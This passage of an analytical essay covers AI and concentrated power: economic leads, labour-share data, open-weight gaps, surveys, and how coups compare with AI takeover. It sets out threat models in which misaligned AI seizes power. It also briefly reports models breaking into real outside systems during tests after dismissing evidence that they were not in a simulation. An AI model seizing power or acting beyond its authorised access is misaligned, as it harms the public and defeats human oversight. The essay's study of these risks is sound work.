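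There are also good reasons to doubt that one country could keep such a lead. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so if the countries producing the other three-quarters of world output formed a bloc, their combined economy would be larger than the leader's and could outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to keep its lead without trading with the others. No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips pass through many countries during production. A sudden break in trade would greatly reduce the leader's output, though the country might accept a short slump in return for lasting dominance.

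The most convincing objection, according to the article, is that others could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere, and copying is hard to prevent when companies compete to sell their products abroad. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. If German factories used it to learn how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. In the example above, if the others matched the leader's 30% growth after five years, the leader's share would stay at 52%.

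To stop this, a government would have to block sales that made its own companies rich. Forethought thinks that could happen if a small group had already taken over the country, or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian states together. Members of such a bloc would worry that, once some of them had outgrown the rest of the world, a majority of that group could outgrow the others. A country that got far ahead might make its lead permanent by being the first to claim the solar system's energy and materials.

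A single company would find it harder. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, worth about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before competitors caught up, its capital would have to double every month. The article's estimate for the period just after human-level AI is about one doubling a year. According to a later note, the company might have AI far beyond human level by the time it tried, which makes success more plausible. The company would also need its government not to intervene.

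### What the data of late 2026 show

American workers received a record low 49.6% of gross domestic income in wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Pay has not necessarily fallen, because the share also shrinks when profits grow faster than pay.

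Nor does it mean that AI is the cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low on a different measure, but the decline on that measure began decades ago. A chart by Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came before today's AI. The long decline is also hard to reconcile with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes labour's share as stable at around 60% for over a century. If the share can fall this far without AI, a further fall is a poor measure of how much AI has replaced people.

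The figures on wealth have more to do with AI. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the financier Steven Rattner compared the holdings of its founders and employees with the wealth of the poorest third of American households. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst 2026) reports that about 5,300 founders and employees held $433 billion, while about 45 million households had $432 billion. The shares fell 8.5% the next day, which brought the founders' and employees' holdings below the households' wealth.

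The comparison shows how quickly AI can make a small group rich, but it also reflects how little the poorest third own, which averages less than $10,000 per household after debts. The employees could not all sell at that day's price, and 5,300 people with shares in one company don't necessarily act together. Wealth is also not the same as political power, as the company's loss in court to the Pentagon two months earlier showed.

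Other figures give little sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled. Output per hour worked was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which was at the low end of the growth rates of the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI were doing the work of much of the labour force, productivity would probably be growing far faster. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He thought the outcome would depend largely on whether competition made AI cheap and widely available or a few companies took most of the gains.

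These figures count against the claim that disempowerment through lost work is well under way, but they can't rule it out for later. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. They would therefore expect good wages and low unemployment at an early stage, but so would a sceptic who thinks AI will keep creating jobs. Labour data may not distinguish between these views until there is little time left to act.

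### Whether voters could tax and redistribute

Even if wages did collapse, voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. 80,000 Hours accepts that existing institutions might manage this. Norway shows that a democracy can spread a windfall widely. Drago and Laine fear that countries competing for AI investment would avoid such taxes, because a country that taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind.

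Redistribution could also make people comfortable without restoring their influence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America in which nobody has a job and candidates win elections by offering the best handouts. Biased AI systems help the parties pick those candidates, while a small group controls foreign policy, investment and the information people see. The public accepts this because everyone is getting richer.

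But people who live on state payments are not always powerless. Pensioners in rich democracies depend heavily on them, and politicians still court their votes. However, pensioners have never had to rely on their votes in a state that needed no human workers or soldiers. Voters would have a stronger position if they secured such taxes, or a share in the companies, while the economy still needed their work.

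### When disempowerment counts as concentration

Hadshar distinguishes power concentration, in which a few hold power, from a power shift, in which many hold power but are not human. Gradual disempowerment could lead to either. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate has often focused on AI enriching a small group of people. They add that AI systems could also end up with much of the power, because they would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

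Much depends on whether anyone still controls the AI systems. If AI runs the companies and ministries and a handful of executives can redirect it, everyone else has lost power to those executives, and the result is extreme power concentration, as at the end of the Apex scenario. If the executives only sign off on recommendations that they can't understand or safely refuse, they have lost power too, however rich they are. Hadshar also describes a less extreme case, in which a fairly broad set of organisations becomes the new authority and elections count for little. Most people would be disempowered, but far more than Torges's 25 would still have a say. Limits on who may own or command AI could help where people still control it, but would do little where the owners had already lost control.

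## Whether power will stay spread, and whether misaligned AI is the greater danger

A small group could dominate only if it kept much better AI than everyone else, or far more of it. Some researchers expect that no group will keep such an advantage for long. Others agree that concentrated power is a danger but think misaligned AI is a greater one, and that trying to keep power spread out could increase the risk from misaligned AI.

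### The case that AI will spread

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that even a transformative technology changes society slowly, because businesses have to build products and reorganise work around it. They expect this change to take decades, with people staying in control throughout. If they are right, courts and governments would have time to deal with a company that was growing too powerful.

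In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more impressed by the technology but reach a similar conclusion. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said this outlook holds unless some break with the past occurs, such as AI that designs its own successors.

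One reason to expect AI to spread is that it is hard to keep from others. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is difficult to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known. Rivals, especially states, can match the best systems within months.

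In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours lists further reasons why power might stay spread. AI may reach a fairly low limit in persuasion or in AI research, so that an intelligence explosion never starts or soon stalls. If future gains come more from letting models compute for longer on each question and less from expensive training, more companies could afford to compete. Voters, journalists and others who have power today would also fight to keep it if they could see what was happening.

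Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi dispute a different part of the argument in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that even human-level AI would not make it possible to run a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, rulers will still depend on officials, who can refuse orders.

### How far the others are behind

Open-weight models offer a rough test of whether power will stay spread, since nobody can easily take them away from the people who have downloaded them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models trailed by 71 to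 130 days at release, so open-weight models have stayed within months of closed ones but have not caught up.

The leading companies' models are also close in capability, so no one company is near a monopoly on the strongest AI. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and Google's best scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

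Anthropic's recent models show how long exclusive access can last under these conditions. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, just below Mythos Preview's 165. Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, although Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

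Half a year is short, but for part of it a private company decided whose software to protect first. The wait could get longer. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is for safety, but while it lasts, outsiders go without models that the company already has. Amodei also said that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which would slightly limit the company's own use.

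Public scores can't show how far ahead the laboratories' unreleased models are. Raschka notes that these models may have reached the same scores earlier. Public scores may also make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Companies with the same model can still have unequal power, because one with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals can run about a hundred times as many copies. A handful of American companies control most of the world's AI computing capacity, and publishing a model's weights doesn't change that.

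### What happens to the gap if progress speeds up

A lag of a few months is reassuring only while progress is fairly steady. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

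If the leaders speed up while the followers stay 4.4 months behind, the followers would become much weaker relative to the leaders. The ratio would rise to 2^1.6, or about 3, if the leaders' doubling time halved, and to 2^4.4, or about 21, if it fell to one month.

Mozilla's own figures support the opposite conclusion for now. They show open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in less than a year if both trends held. However, Raschka's lag figures show no steady narrowing since 2024.

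There are signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This does not necessarily mean eight times as much progress, and Anthropic says that AI cannot yet build its successor unaided and that it will not inevitably become able to. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports second-hand that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.

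Kapoor and colleagues think such measures give too much weight to tasks whose results are easy to check. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Companies have since released stronger models, and the group plans to repeat the tests. If agents began to pass, Narayanan's condition would be close to failing, and the months-long gap would be much less reassuring.

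The evidence so far favours power staying spread, but it does not show that power would stay spread during an intelligence explosion, which is the case that most worries 80,000 Hours and Forethought.

### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR emailed its members and those of an international network of policy institutes, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Of the respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% were in North America, 41% were 65 or older and only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science.

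In a CFR survey of experts, respondents moved a slider between 0, where two or three actors can build frontier systems, and 100, where dozens can do so independently. About 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, but only 10% chose a value between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, attribute the split to two views of the technology. One is that bigger models will keep bringing better results, so frontier AI will stay expensive and few will be able to build it. The other is that new methods or chips will make good models small and cheap enough for many to build.

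The slim majority who expected diffusion comes from the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 57% of those aged 35 to 64 (61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64).

The question was about who can build AI, so the answers don't give the odds of extreme power concentration. If there are only two or three builders, they might be democracies whose voters still have a say. Even with dozens of builders, one could own most of the chips.

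Respondents agreed much more about the weakness of governments. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, and 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states. Brandt and Segal report that their top concerns included regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. That would seriously weaken the case for diffusion, which relies on institutions to adapt and step in.

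The survey is weaker evidence of how widespread this fear is. In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked where institutions' failure to keep up was most likely to cause instability. It offered four specific answers, and Brandt and Segal name three of them as top concerns.

More than 60% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would lead to greater concentration. A failure to control AI could therefore leave it in fewer hands, even if no one planned that.

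### Taking power for itself or for someone else

Tom Davidson, lead author of the coup paper, thinks AI-enabled coups and AI takeover would work in much the same way. In both cases, AI systems become better than people at the skills needed to seize power, then seize it either for themselves, if they are misaligned, or for a small group they are loyal to. Davidson considers coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected, and has argued that rule by one person might even be worse than rule by AI.

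A coup could also become an AI takeover. Plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust it with a great deal, and they can't ask many people to check it, because most people would oppose the plan. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the plotters would already have taken power from everyone who might have stopped it. The AI might leave the new ruler in place for a while as a useful figurehead.

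This matters for an argument that preventing coups could do harm. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that AI is misaligned and will take over if no human does so first. Without a coup, the expected loss is 20% of that value. If a coup always prevented the AI takeover, by ending the race to build stronger systems, the loss would be 10%.

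But a coup carried out by misaligned AI would not prevent an AI takeover. If the human ruler kept power only in the 80% of cases where the AI was aligned, the expected loss would be 20% + (80% × 10%) = 28%, which is worse than no coup. The truth could lie between these figures, since a secure ruler might slow development and make later systems safer. The answer depends on how often a coup would stop a takeover that would otherwise happen, and nobody has good evidence on that.

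Solving alignment would remove the danger of AI takeover, but it would also give anyone trying to seize power a more reliable tool. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the common view that once people have aligned AI, they can use it to solve all their other problems. 80,000 Hours points out that doubt about alignment may protect people. Someone who fears that AI will turn on its user has less reason to attempt a coup with it, and businesses and governments with the same fear will use less AI.

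Would-be rulers have grounds for such doubt today. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during tests, after discounting evidence that they were not in a simulation. Still, such doubt may not deter a reckless plotter, and anyone who feared that a rival was about to seize power might accept the risk.

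Whether an AI would help with a coup depends partly on what developers align it to. A system that obeys its owner in everything would help, while one that puts the law or its own values first might refuse. But an AI that can defy its owner is harder to correct, and its values might be wrong. A possible compromise is a system that refuses to join a coup but never resists attempts to retrain it or switch it off. Anyone who could retrain it could then remove the refusal, so other people would have to watch over the training.

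### Central control or spread power

A single developer of advanced AI would have no competitor to beat and so less reason to skimp on safety. It could also keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, away from people who would misuse them. 80,000 Hours takes both points seriously and adds that the risk of war between great powers would disappear if one country held all the power. If releasing an open-weight model turns out to be a mistake, nobody can recall the model.

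Extreme power concentration might be just as hard to undo, and the sole developer would hold the power that others fear. Bengio had the same worry about licensing. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, agreements between countries and better alignment techniques could together reduce the other risks, so the world does not have to choose between a benevolent dictatorship and a catastrophe. The path to a single developer could also be dangerous, because competitors would take bigger risks to avoid losing if everyone expected the winner to take everything. 80,000 Hours concludes that it isn't clear whether concentration would reduce or increase the other risks from AI.

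Narayanan opposes central control more firmly, arguing that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate both corporate and government power. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and even paid access to closed ones, to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They expect these controls to grow as the technology advances, and see the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as an early warning.

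Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Schools, hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own weak points, and suppliers of synthetic biology materials could screen orders more carefully. They point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites until better software and payments for reporting flaws improved defences. They concede that the change was painful and that the US government is poor at such patient work. Resilience also depends on defenders being able to counter whatever AI helps attackers build, and some weapons may have no cheap defence. In that case, some restrictions on the most capable systems would still be necessary.

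Other proposals lie in between. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those that developers have shown to be safe. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) calls for a research commons in which scientists from many institutions share the resources to work at the frontier. Tiered release leaves much of the power with whoever judges the risk. A commons would spread that power, but it would need enough money and chips to keep up with the companies.

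### Measures that serve both aims, and how they can backfire

Some safeguards avoid the trade-off. Audits of an AI system's goals can reveal both goals it picked up in training and a secret loyalty that someone put there. If companies had to disclose what their systems can do and how they use them internally, outsiders would have a better chance of noticing either danger. Tighter security has a more mixed effect. 80,000 Hours accepts that it slows the spread of AI by making theft harder, but expects it to reduce concentration overall because it also makes it harder for insiders to tamper with models.

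Working on the problem can also make it worse. 80,000 Hours warns that published accounts of how a small group might take over could give people ideas, and that talk of power grabs could prompt people to try to seize power before someone else does. A safeguard against one group may also help another. For example, more government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to take power but could make it easier for an official. A president worried about coups might put allies in charge of the laboratories. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, to detailed plans of how a takeover might happen.

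Michael Dickens, responding to Hadshar's post about the profile, proposed banning superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, and objected that 80,000 Hours had left this option out. Dickens called the ban a stopgap. While it lasted, it would prevent a superintelligence, or anyone using one, from taking power.

A ban would have to start early to work. Davidson and colleagues think AI could help with a coup once it outperforms top experts at certain skills, a level short of superintelligence. AI that matched human researchers might also start an intelligence explosion, so the ban might have to cover human-level systems too, perhaps quite soon. It would need inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, because a government that exempted its own project would gain the monopoly the ban was meant to prevent.

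The condition for lifting the ban also matters. If "safe" meant only that the AI would do what its operators wanted, governments would allow superintelligence just when a would-be ruler no longer had to fear it. To protect against both dangers, a ban would have to last until there were also reliable limits on who could command the AI and what they could order it to do.
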